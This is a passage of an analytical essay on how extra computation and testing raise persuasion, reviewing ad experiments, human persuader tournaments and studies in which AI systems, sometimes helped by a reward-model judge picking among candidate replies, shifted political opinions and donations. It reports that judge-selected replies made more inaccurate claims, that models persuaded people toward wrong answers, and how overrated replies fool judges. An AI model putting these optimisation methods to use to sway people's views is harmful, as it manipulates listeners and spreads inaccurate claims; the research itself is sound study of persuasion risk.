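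*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports two preliminary tests, early in the Covid pandemic, in which people rated several messages as significantly more persuasive than a standard public health message. The researchers then ran experiments on four messages. All four made people more willing to take precautions than no message did, but none was consistently better than the standard one. A message that appealed to reciprocity looked better at first, but not in a nearly identical study about two weeks later. The researchers thought the first result might have been a false positive, as can happen when a message scores well because of who happened to read it, though opinions about the pandemic could also have hardened in between.

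### When the outcome is a purchase

People's survey answers are noisy, and their spending is far noisier. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) studied 25 randomised online advertising experiments that large US retailers and financial firms ran at a total cost of $2.8 million.

Their typical retail campaign cost 14 cents per person. If the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit, it has to sell an extra 35 cents' worth per person to make a 25% return. Sales over the period averaged $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot. The retailer is therefore looking for an effect of about 0.5% of the standard deviation, compared with 5% for the 1 pp difference in the panel example. The number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of this percentage, so the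 retailer needs more than a hundred times as many people as the panel example.

An experiment with two million people, half of whom see the ads, would detect this effect about 95% of the time. With 200,000 people, it would detect it only 26% of the time. Only three of the 25 experiments Lewis and Rao studied could reliably distinguish a campaign that returned 50% from one that broke even. To distinguish a 10% return from breaking even, the median retail experiment would have to be 61 times larger. In the published version of the study, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide.

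Choosing between two ads is harder than testing whether one works, because the difference between them is usually smaller than the effect of either. If retail ads differed by about half their average effect, as the political ads did, the retailer would have to detect a difference of 17 or 18 cents, which would take four times as many people as testing whether one ad works. Lewis and Rao say their results may not apply to small firms or new products, where sales could vary less relative to the effect of an ad.

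An advertiser also can't save money by skipping randomisation and comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't, because advertisers aim ads at likely buyers. Lewis and Rao give the example of an ad that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 for each extra sale, so it breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If the people who saw it were already ten percentage points more likely to buy, that difference would be 600 times the effect the ad needs to break even.

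A campaign can survey people's opinions, which are much cheaper to measure than purchases or votes. But opinions are only a proxy for what people do, and they may become a weaker one as the weeks pass.

### Choosing persuaders by tournament

A campaign can also test the people who do the persuading. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did this on a large scale to find strong human opponents for AI systems in the experiments that Clark summarised (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In a UK tournament, 1,154 people recruited online held 9,475 text conversations about political issues with 2,634 listeners. The tournament had four rounds over three weeks, and the persuaders with the highest estimated ability advanced after each round. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to a new experiment, and 87 took part.

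The persuaders selected through the tournament moved opinion by 7.2 percentage points relative to a control group (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 8.7). A group of 132 ordinary people who had not been through the tournament moved it by 4.7 points (3.3 to 6.1). The 7.2-point estimate comes from 993 new conversations, so it doesn't include the luck that helped some people advance in the tournament.

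But the groups differed in pay and preparation. The ordinary persuaders earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top 10%. The selected ones earned £24 an hour plus a performance-based bonus of about £8 per conversation, and the top four won prizes of £250 to £1,000. They also had four days to prepare and had practised in about 13 tournament conversations, though they were told only whether they had advanced, not how persuasive they had been.

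The selection formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the 2.5-point gap could have come from choosing the right people. Hackenburg and colleagues' pooled estimate of the standard deviation in persuaders' ability is about 0.7 pp, but their figures for the selected group alone imply about 2 pp. With 20 pp of noise in each conversation and 13 conversations per person, picking the top tenth would gain about 0.2 pp at the smaller spread and 1.2 pp at the larger. So selection probably explains less than half of the gap, unless ordinary people vary more than either figure suggests. Money, preparation, practice and some luck in the new experiment would account for the rest.

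The tournament shows that testing in rounds with thousands of live conversations is practical. Listeners in the later experiments earned about £12 an hour, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. At those rates, the tournament's listeners cost about £27,000, not counting any pay for the persuaders.

### Respondents against computation

The panel of 1,600 costs $4,000 at $2.50 per respondent. If a language model costs $10 per million tokens (the word fragments in which companies price text), a 300-word letter costs about 0.4 cents and sixteen letters cost about six cents. The campaign could generate a million letters for the price of the panel. If the model reasoned for 10,000 tokens before writing each letter, sixteen would cost less than two dollars.

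For video, the main expense is making the ad, for which Hewitt and colleagues allow $15,000. Testing it on 717 people costs about $1,800. If models could produce good video ads for a few dollars, campaigns could afford to make many more, and respondents would then be the main expense for video too.

Testing on people is also slower. The UK tournament averaged about 450 conversations a day, so 1,600 would take about three and a half days. A panel that only reads a short letter and answers a few questions could finish in perhaps a day, or two with a second round, while a model can write the sixteen letters in about a minute.

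Whether $4,000 is a lot depends on how many people will read the winning letter. If it goes to a million people and the survey result holds in the field, a gain of 0.82 pp would mean 8,200 more supporters at about 49 cents each. The true gain would be smaller, but even a tenth of 0.82 pp might be good value. A chatbot talking to one person would be spending $4,000 to make that person less than one percentage point more likely to agree, and the survey answers would arrive after the conversation had ended.

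Testing messages on people works, but the gain grows with the number of respondents. If the campaign doubles its spending on computation and keeps the same panel, it gets twice as many drafts but can't tell any more reliably which are better. Doubling the panel to 3,200 costs another $4,000 and raises the best gain from 0.82 to 1.03 percentage points.

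## A learned judge: choosing among 12 to 20 replies at each turn

With a learned judge, developers pay most of the cost of testing messages up front. They pay for many conversations once and train a reward model to predict, from the text alone, how far a conversation will shift someone's opinion. Scoring another reply then costs very little, so developers can use more compute to choose among more replies, provided the predictions are good enough.

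*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports the closest existing test of this on live listeners. It appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and in *Science* that December. Kobi Hackenburg also led the later UK tournament of human persuaders.

### How the experiments worked

The work consists of three studies, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position, for example that police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public. They then talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the position again. A typical conversation had seven turns and took nine minutes. In the two studies that used a judge, a control group chatted with GPT-4o about something harmless, such as cats. A percentage point of persuasive effect means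 one point on the rating scale, not 1% of participants changing sides.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained the judge, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations from the first study. They cut each conversation off after every turn and trained the judge to predict, from the unfinished conversation, how persuasive the whole would be. The judge can therefore score a reply before the participant sees it. It also learned to predict the participant's next message, whether they would give the latest reply a thumbs up, and how they would rate the conversation. The researchers added these tasks to stop the judge from fitting chance patterns in the opinion data.

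In the second study, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies after each message from the participant. The judge scored them in real time, and the system sent the highest-scoring one. The third study used 20 candidates per turn, according to the methods section of Hackenburg and colleagues' preprint.

Listeners in the 2026 experiments earned £12 an hour. At that rate, 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000. That is far more than a single panel would cost, but spread over a million later conversations it comes to 10p each.

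### What the judge added

Hackenburg and colleagues tested two open models, whose weights anyone can download, and several commercial ones. The commercial models included GPT-3.5, which was already outdated, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most capable models of early 2025. All are old by now. The table gives persuasive effects in percentage points, relative to the control group.

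| Model | Candidates per turn | Without judge | With judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (open) | 12 | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Llama-3.1-405B (open) | 12 | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 12 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |
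| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |

Across the open models combined, the judge added 2.32 points (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75) to a baseline of 7.3. This is strong evidence against the premise that good proxies for live listeners probably do not exist. The judge, acting as a proxy, picked replies for new people, who changed their minds more than they would have otherwise.

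For the commercial models, the judge made no measurable difference in the second study (−0.08 points, interval −1.05 to 0.88) and a small difference in the third (+0.80 points, interval 0.33 to 1.26). The second study's comparison had about 4,000 participants, against nearly 18,000 in the third, and its interval includes 0.80, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

With the judge's help, the small Llama model was slightly more persuasive than GPT-4o alone in the same study. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. But the judge was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the system still relied on a large model. Someone without access to one would need a smaller judge, which might be less accurate.

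The experiment also had no condition in which GPT-4o picked the replies without the extra training. Some of the 2.32 points may therefore have come from GPT-4o's general ability to recognise a clear and relevant reply, rather than from training on the 56,283 conversations. The gain is the same for a developer either way, but its source affects whether the judge would still help a better model, because a judge that mainly weeds out poor replies will add little once a model stops writing them.

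### Why imitation added so little

The same researchers also tried training the open models to imitate the most persuasive conversations. They dropped conversations with the weaker models and predicted each remaining participant's final opinion from their initial opinion and background. They then kept the quarter of conversations in which opinion moved furthest beyond the prediction. Training on about 9,000 of these added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.

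Noise probably explains much of this. Suppose, as in the panel example, that one person's answer has 20 points of noise and that conversations differ in true effect by a standard deviation of 1 point. The top quarter of conversations would then be only 0.06 points more persuasive than average. If the standard deviation were 2 points, the gain would be 0.25 points. Most of the "successful" conversations would have been selected because of the participant they happened to involve, so a model that copied them perfectly would have gained very little.

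The judge learned from equally noisy answers, but it used the failures as well as the successes, and it could average out the noise over many similar conversations. The result fits Setlur and colleagues' theorem that methods which score attempts do better than methods which only copy good ones. But the comparison was unequal, because the judge had six times as much training data as the imitator and used at least twelve times as much computation to produce each reply.

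A smaller experiment found the opposite pattern. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 people in the United States read texts on ten political issues. Training a Llama model to imitate persuasive arguments made it 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive than the version before it. Further training on pairs of arguments, which taught the model to favour the one that had moved a reader more, added only 0.03.

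Noise may explain this result too. Dalmiere and colleagues built the pairs from rating changes in an existing dataset, and if each change reflects a single reader, the "better" argument will often have won by chance. With about 167 people per condition, the experiment could also have missed a gain of up to roughly 0.2 standard deviations. It tested a training method rather than selection among several replies, so it provides little evidence about extra computation at the time of answering.

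### Similar replies or a weak judge

The selection formula, gain = ρ × σ × m(N), helps explain why the judge improved commercial models so much less than open ones. The expected maximum, m(N), is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20. Dividing the gains by m(N) puts ρσ, the judge's accuracy times the spread of the replies, at about 1.4 points for the open models and 0.4 for the commercial models in the third study.

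The system chose about seven times during the conversation, rather than once as assumed above, so each choice had to add only a third of a point to reach 2.32. If the effects of replies are independent and add up, seven choices among 12 replies gain as much as one choice among tens of thousands of complete conversations. Nobody could hold that many conversations with the same listener.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies were too alike for selection to help much. If so, σ is small, and a better verifier would not solve the problem. They cite a chart in their supplement showing how widely the judge's scores vary for each model. But the spread of scores can differ from the spread of the replies' actual effects. If a judge makes the best predictions it can from the text, the standard deviation of its scores equals ρσ, the same product that can be inferred from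 the gains. Scores that lie close together could therefore mean that the replies are equally persuasive, or that the judge can't tell which are better.

Some independent evidence supports the researchers' explanation. In the first study, GPT-4o held about 33,000 of the persuasive conversations, twice as many as all the other models combined, so the judge should have been most accurate on GPT-4o's replies. Yet the August 2024 version of GPT-4o gained almost nothing from the judge in either study. Either that model's replies differed little in their effects, or the differences depended on the listener in ways the judge could not predict, even when it had the listener's personal details.

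Another possible explanation is that the open models produced more poor replies. The researchers had given them only basic conversational training, so some of their replies were probably confused or irrelevant. Such replies increase the spread and are easy for a judge to spot. Companies had trained the commercial models much more thoroughly, so most of their replies would be good, and the differences between them would be harder to see. σ and ρ would then both be lower for commercial models.

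### Choosing among different strategies

Hackenburg and colleagues think their results understate what selection can do. Each conversation used one of eight prompts, which told the model, for example, to tell stories, appeal to moral values or cite evidence. All the candidates at a given turn came from the same prompt, so the judge could not choose between these strategies. Candidates from different prompts would differ more.

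The prompts did differ considerably in the third study, where their average effects had a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. If the judge's accuracy was 0.5, the spread of replies within a prompt would be about 0.9 points. For a judge with that accuracy choosing among 20 replies from randomly chosen prompts, the formula gives a gain of about 2 points, compared with the 0.8 that the researchers found.

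But a developer who always used the best prompt, which asked for facts and evidence, would have gained about 3 points over the average prompt without a judge. Selecting across prompts is worthwhile only if it gains more than that, which could happen, for instance, if some listeners respond better to stories or if the best approach changes during a conversation.

### The cost in accuracy

Selection by the judge also increased the number of checkable claims the open models made by 1.15 per conversation, and lowered the share of claims that were accurate by 2.22 percentage points. The changes in accuracy were smaller for the commercial models and not statistically significant. To measure accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate each claim from 0 to 100, and counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional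 fact-checkers.

The extra claims explain only part of the judge's success. Across the different prompts, the researchers found that each additional claim went with 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the judge's 1.15 extra claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it added.

Falsehoods don't seem to be what made the chosen replies persuasive. In a separate test, the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up evidence whenever that would be more convincing. The accuracy of its claims fell by 2.5 points, but it was no more persuasive than when told to use real information, and possibly slightly less. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, gives a possible reason for the link between persuasiveness and inaccuracy. A model that puts more claims into a reply may run out of reliable facts and start using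 weaker ones.

The judge was not trained to predict accuracy, so its choices did not guard against this loss. Selecting replies only for persuasion will worsen any other quality if worsening it raises the score even slightly, or comes with something else that does. The loss here is probably avoidable. Imitation had raised the open models' accuracy by 4.89 points, and the models that combined imitation with the judge were as persuasive as those with the judge alone. If the two effects on accuracy add up, the combination would be more than two points more accurate than the original models. A developer could also run the automatic fact-check on each candidate and discard the inaccurate ones, since facts, unlike changes of mind, can often be checked before a reply is sent.

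### Why 12 and 20 do not make a curve

To learn how persuasion changes with extra computation, researchers would have to test the same model with different numbers of candidates in the same experiment. One of these studies compared a single candidate with 12, and the other compared a single candidate with 20. The open models appeared only in the study with 12. GPT-4.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o appeared in both studies, and each gained more with 20 candidates, but the differences are well within the margin of error.

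Even a direct comparison of 12 candidates with 20 would have shown little. According to the formula, the extra eight would add about 0.1 points for the commercial models, and an experiment would need more than 700,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that. For the open models, the difference would be about 0.34 points, and the same chance of detecting it would require roughly 64,000 participants.

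A gain at 12 candidates also doesn't guarantee a larger one at 100. Suppose the judge could only spot bad replies, and a quarter of a model's replies were bad. The chance that all 12 candidates are bad would be less than one in ten million, so adding more candidates would bring almost no further gain.

### When harder selection backfires

Overoptimisation is the other risk. In the 2022 experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, where a reward model stood in for people, the true reward under best-of-N followed the curve

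d × (α − β × d),

where d is the square root of K, the measure from the introduction of how far selection moves answers from what the model would ordinarily produce. The constant α describes how fast the reward rises at first, and β how much harder selection hurts. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and then falls.

The value of d is 1.25 for 12 candidates, 1.43 for 20, and 2.43 for 1,000. If the gain peaked at 1,000 candidates, it would already have reached 76% of its maximum at 12 and 83% at 20. Those two points alone would not show that the curve would later turn down.

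A simple model helps explain the curve from those experiments. Suppose a reply's score is its true effect plus an error independent of that effect, and the true effects follow a normal distribution. A reply with a very high score may be very persuasive, or the judge may have made a large error. Which is more likely depends on how rare large errors are.

If the errors also follow a normal distribution, which has "light tails", very large errors are about as rare as very persuasive replies. A higher score then always means a better reply on average, and the gain grows linearly with m(N), as the selection formula assumes.

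Now suppose that large errors are somewhat more common and follow an exponential tail, meaning that each additional point makes an error rarer by the same factor. Each additional point of true effect becomes rarer by an ever larger factor, so beyond a certain score, nearly all of any further increase is error and the gain levels off. If errors become rarer by a factor of about 2.7 every b points, the gain can never exceed σ²/b. With σ and b both at 2 points and errors equally likely in either direction, the judge's accuracy is 0.58 and its gain can't exceed 2 points. A judge with the same accuracy but normal errors would gain 3.7 points from 1,000 candidates.

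If the judge's errors have heavy tails, huge errors are rare but not vanishingly rare, so an extremely high score nearly always belongs to an ordinary reply that the judge has badly overrated. As N grows, the gain from selection rises, peaks and falls back towards zero, and a choice from a million candidates may be little better than a random one. Selection does harm only if the errors are related to the true effects, so that the replies the judge overrates also tend to be worse than average for the listener.

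The table shows this for a judge with a ρσ of 1 point. In the middle column, the judge always scores 1% of replies above the rest, even though they are of average persuasiveness. In the last column, these replies are 3 points less persuasive than average, perhaps because they are overbearing.

| Candidates (N) | No replies fool the judge | 1% fool it, average effect | 1% fool it and put listeners off |
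|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 pp | 1.0 pp | 0.9 pp |
| 12 | 1.6 pp | 1.4 pp | 1.1 pp |
| 20 | 1.9 pp | 1.5 pp | 1.0 pp |
| 100 | 2.5 pp | 0.9 pp | −1.0 pp |
| 1,000 | 3.2 pp | 0.0 pp | −3.0 pp |

At 12 or 20 candidates, all three judges would look useful in an experiment. Since nobody knows ρσ in advance, a gain of 1.4 points could come from a sound judge or from a slightly more accurate one with a serious flaw. The Levers experiments are therefore good evidence that mild selection works, but almost none about strong selection.

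Best-of-N has some built-in protection against replies that fool the judge, because it can only choose from what the model would write anyway. If one reply in a million fools the judge, a batch of 1,000 will contain such a reply only 0.1% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same judge is riskier because it changes the model and can make such replies common.

About 1,400 participants would be enough to test what strong selection does. If the formula holds for the open models, going from 12 candidates per turn to 1,000 would raise the gain from 2.3 points to 4.6, and an experiment of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would have the same chance of detecting the change if the gain fell to zero instead.

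## Gains without a judge: more information and longer reasoning

A system can benefit from extra computation without a judge of persuasion, by putting more information into each reply or reasoning for longer before it writes one. If either method works well enough, the lack of a good verifier matters much less. There is fairly strong evidence that extra information persuades people, at least for some models. The evidence on longer reasoning is thin, and much of it comes from experiments where the listener was another AI system.

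### AI against debaters and canvassers

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues published four experiments comparing AI systems with expert human persuaders, some of whom came from the UK tournament. In three of them, the researchers measured changes of opinion much as in the Levers experiments, but on ten UK policy positions, and did not tell listeners whether they were talking to an AI system or a person. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

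The most persuasive human group was 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves and spent an average of eight paid hours on research. They moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points relative to the control group, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than they did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). Nineteen professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, moved opinion by 6.9 points, 5.9 points less than the AI systems.

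The fourth experiment measured donations. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p, or 14.7p more than the canvassers. Giving away money is better evidence of persuasion than a rating, although the stakes were low.

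The published methods include no judge that scored replies before listeners saw them, but earlier experiments on people had helped to choose the prompts. The prompt for the policy conversations, which asked for facts and evidence, had been the best of eight in the Levers experiments. Those experiments therefore served as a verifier once, in advance, without adding work to each conversation.

### Holding the AI to human speed

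Debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words. The AI systems wrote 294 words and responded in under a second. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some AI systems write messages as short as the debaters' and wait about 92 seconds before each one. The models didn't follow word limits reliably, so the researchers adjusted the target daily until the overall average came close to the debaters'.

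In the same experiment, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool and then debated again. The tool let them practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had changed minds, and read what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Coaching added 1.0 point to their persuasiveness, which was not statistically significant. The unconstrained AI still beat them by 4.1 points, but the constrained AI tied with them (a difference of 0.0, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

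The comparison isn't perfectly even. The constrained AI's conversations averaged 6.4 turns and the coached debaters' averaged 4.7, so the AI still wrote about 350 words per conversation, compared with the debaters' 280. The platform also blocked copying and pasting, whereas a real campaigner could paste in prepared paragraphs, and debaters couldn't type while they waited for a reply. The test changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more.

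An unconstrained system wrote about 1,900 words per conversation. At $10 per million tokens, the additional words, roughly 1,550, cost about two cents, and persuasion was 4.2 points higher. In the earlier example, a $4,000 panel added 0.82 points, although a campaign could reuse the letter the panel chose.

The listener's reading time soon limits this method, and more computation can't increase it. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, 1,900 words take eight minutes, and the typical conversation lasted 14. Twice as much text would take about 16 minutes to read, longer than the typical conversation.

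### Why claim count is not a safe target

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the number of factual claims it can make. An automated fact-checker counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation for the unconstrained AI and about 12 for the constrained one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of claims predicted persuasive effect better than the number of words did.

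More claims might help because each one persuades the listener a little more, or because listeners take a long list as a sign of a strong case. They might also raise the chance that a listener hears the argument she is most open to. In that case, the process resembles best-of-N with the listener as the verifier, since the system can send all 37 claims without predicting which will work on her. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

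The evidence for using claim count as a verifier of persuasiveness is weak, although a program can count the claims in a draft with very little compute. The correlation rests on 13 averages, from groups that differed in many other ways, and the detailed results don't fit it well. The figures for the coached debaters imply that they made about 3 claims per conversation before coaching and 4.6 after it. Between the uncoached debaters and the unconstrained AI, which made 37 claims, the effect rises by 4.6 points, or 6.0 in an analysis that estimates the AI's effect separately for each study. This works out to 1.3 to 1.7 points for each doubling of claims. At that rate, the constrained AI, with 12 claims, should have beaten the coached debaters by about 2 points, but it only tied with them. Cutting the AI from 37 claims to 12 should have reduced its effect by 2.1 to 2.7 points, but the effect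 fell by 4.2. The debaters seem to have got more out of each claim, and the limits on the AI probably also removed something other than claims, such as the explanation around each one.

A system that maximised claim count could also raise its score by inventing facts or by splitting one fact into three. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and counting only the accurate ones lowered the R² to 0.75. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

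Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that asking models for more information doesn't always help. They tested seven models with 19,145 participants on two US policy issues, comparing a plain instruction to persuade with the information prompt from the Levers experiments. The table gives results from the second of their two experiments. Effects are the percentage of participants who came to hold the view the chatbot argued for, minus the same percentage in a control group, so they aren't comparable with points on a 0–100 rating scale.

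| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

Most of these figures have standard errors of 3 to 5 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. But GPT-4.1 had a similar drop in the first experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7, with standard errors of only about one point. The information prompt had no advantage on average across all the models.

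Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Using sources and numbers had no detectable association with changes of opinion. Urging the listener to act, for example by signing a petition, had the strongest association. The causation may run the other way, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already being persuaded. Still, a developer who started optimizing for the number of claims after the British experiments might have made a GPT model less persuasive.

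### Reasoning that the listener never sees

The throughput test changed how much text reached the listener. In mathematics, much of the benefit of test-time scaling comes from reasoning that the user never needs to read. A persuasive system could use hidden reasoning to search for evidence, discard weak drafts or consider what the listener meant by her last message.

The throughput test doesn't show whether any of this helps. The constrained AI did no extra reasoning during its 92-second delays, because the software just held each finished message back for a randomly chosen time. The unconstrained systems responded in under a second, which leaves little time for long reasoning, so their lead over the debaters probably didn't depend on it. The earlier paper *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) also found an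 advantage for a model with no separate reasoning phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at steering people's quiz answers than humans who could earn cash bonuses, whether it was arguing for the right answer or the wrong one.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, switched reasoning on and off, but their listeners were language models. In the main test, one model tried to persuade another that had answered a multiple-choice question correctly to accept a wrong answer. When the persuading model reasoned first and sent its reasoning along with its argument, its success rate was 21 percentage points higher than when it withheld the reasoning. When it reasoned but sent only the argument, its success rate compared with not reasoning at all fell by 8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 for Qwen3-32B, but rose by 1.7 for Hunyuan-7B.

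Hidden reasoning therefore didn't reliably help. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the persuader's thinking may have introduced conflicting points into its argument. That is plausible when a model has to defend an answer that careful thought shows to be wrong. A campaign usually defends a debatable position, so reasoning might help it more.

To find out why visible reasoning worked, the researchers replaced it with other material. They used one pair of small models, Hunyuan-7B as the persuader and Qwen2.5-7B as the listener.

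| What accompanied the argument | Listeners persuaded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| A different model's reasoning | 32.4% |

Most of the gain came from length. Increasing the padding from 20 tokens to 1,000 raised the success rate from 47.0% to 67.8%. Content still mattered, since another model's reasoning made the argument less persuasive than no reasoning at all. A page of random characters is unlikely to change a human reader's mind, so these results are weak evidence about people, but they are a reason to be cautious about using AI listeners as judges.

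### Planning what to say to a particular listener

Longer reasoning might help most when a persuader has to work out what the listener knows and wants. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) built a game around this skill, in which a listener chooses among three policy proposals. Each proposal affects the same three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the listener doesn't know four of them. Learning a particular two of the four makes the persuader's favourite the best choice, but learning all four makes a different proposal best, so the persuader has to decide what to leave out.

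In the "revealed" version, the persuader can see what the listener knows and values, while in the "hidden" version the persuader has to ask or guess. Moore and colleagues compared human persuaders with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, against three kinds of listener: a program that always picked the best proposal given the facts it had, people role-playing assigned values, and people acting on their own values. The table gives the share of games in which the listener chose the persuader's favourite proposal.

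| Listener | Version | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| People playing a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People playing a role | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

In the revealed version, a persuader can reliably check what will persuade the program. The persuader can disclose the four missing facts in only sixteen combinations, and can work out what the program would choose after each. Reasoning should help with this, and o3 did far better than people.

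In the hidden version, o3 did no better than chance, which the researchers put at about 10%. The program answered questions truthfully, so o3 could have asked for the information that the revealed version provides. But it asked fewer questions than human persuaders (4.7 per game against 6.1) and disclosed more than twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5), although disclosing too many spoils the plan.

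Yet o3 persuaded 51% of the people playing a role in the hidden version, while asking less than one question every two games. The same disclosures would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. The role-players' choices never served their assigned values worse than the program's would have, and served them better in 19% of all the role-playing games. Moore and colleagues suggest that people volunteered what they cared about, and went along with the persuader when they lost nothing by it.

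So o3 could persuade people without the careful planning that the program required. That weakens the case that more reasoning about the listener would make a system much more persuasive, but the evidence is limited. The researchers ran o3 at its default settings and never varied how long it reasoned. The samples were small, and the 94% came from only 18 games. The researchers also excluded more than 40% of the games with people because the listener's first choice didn't match her assigned or stated values. In the hidden version, o3's lead over human persuaders was not statistically significant with either group of people.

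### The missing experiment

No published experiment on people appears to have varied reasoning effort while holding everything else fixed. Chen and colleagues varied the model, the prompt, the issue and the side the chatbot argued for. Comparing models with different reasoning abilities is a poor substitute, because companies also train them differently. Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall in both of Chen and colleagues' experiments, even though xAI, its developer, reported that it scored about twice as high as o3 on a broad test of expert knowledge and reasoning.

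A clean test would use one model and one prompt, randomly assign short or long reasoning, and keep reply length and delay the same in both conditions. If the data were about as noisy as in the Levers experiments, roughly 7,400 conversations would give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain. Hackenburg and colleagues collected more than twice that many across their four experiments with expert humans.

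The researchers would also have to measure how long the model actually reasoned. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that, on tasks such as arithmetic and logic, raising or lowering a model's reasoning-effort setting usually changed the length of its reasoning only slightly. The setting worked more like an upper limit, so a test that relied on it could find no effect only because the model had barely reasoned any longer.

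### Which parts of persuasion can be checked

Until someone runs that experiment, the best way to estimate what longer reasoning could add is to identify which parts of the work a system can check for itself.

Extra computation most clearly helps with finding facts. A system can search for evidence, compare each claim with its source and drop claims the source doesn't support. More computation should therefore make its claims more accurate and give it more well-supported claims to use on obscure subjects, where it might otherwise run out. The immediate gain in persuasion may be small if listeners respond about equally to true and false claims. Accuracy probably matters more when listeners can look things up or will talk to the system again.

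A system can list the objections a listener has raised and check that its draft addresses each one, but it can't check whether she will find the answers satisfying. In the conversations that Chen and colleagues analysed, opinions changed less when there was more rebuttal. This doesn't prove that arguing back does harm, since stubborn listeners may simply attract more rebuttal. But it doesn't support the idea that answering every objection makes a system more persuasive. The listener's next message provides some feedback, but only on the reply she received.

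Consistency is easier because a system can compare a draft with everything it has already said and remove any contradictions. A six-turn conversation has few chances for contradiction, and once the contradictions are gone, further checking adds nothing.

These checks can remove bad replies, but many good ones will pass. A system might confirm that two replies about a tax are accurate, consistent with what it said before, and relevant to a voter's worry about her household bills. It can't tell from these checks which one she would find patronising.

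## Lasting change and action: what an immediate rating misses

A judge that could tell which reply the voter would find patronising might still be predicting the wrong thing. With enough respondents, a campaign can learn almost exactly how a letter changes opinion five minutes after people read it. But if the campaign needs votes in six months, that figure may be little help in choosing which letter to send.

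Persuaders differ in whether they need people to act and how long they need a change of opinion to last. A charity collecting donations needs people to act once, and it keeps the money even if they later lose interest. A group trying to change a country's view of asylum needs opinions to stay changed. An election campaign needs opinions to last until polling day and then turn into votes, though fading matters less in the final week. In the selection formula, ρ is the verifier's accuracy for one outcome, so a survey panel can have a high ρ for today's rating and a low one for a vote in six months.

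### Opinion up to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people who had talked to AI systems or to expert human persuaders. Of the 4,055 listeners in the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 rated the same policy positions again 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The table shows persuasive effects relative to the control group, and both columns cover the same conversations.

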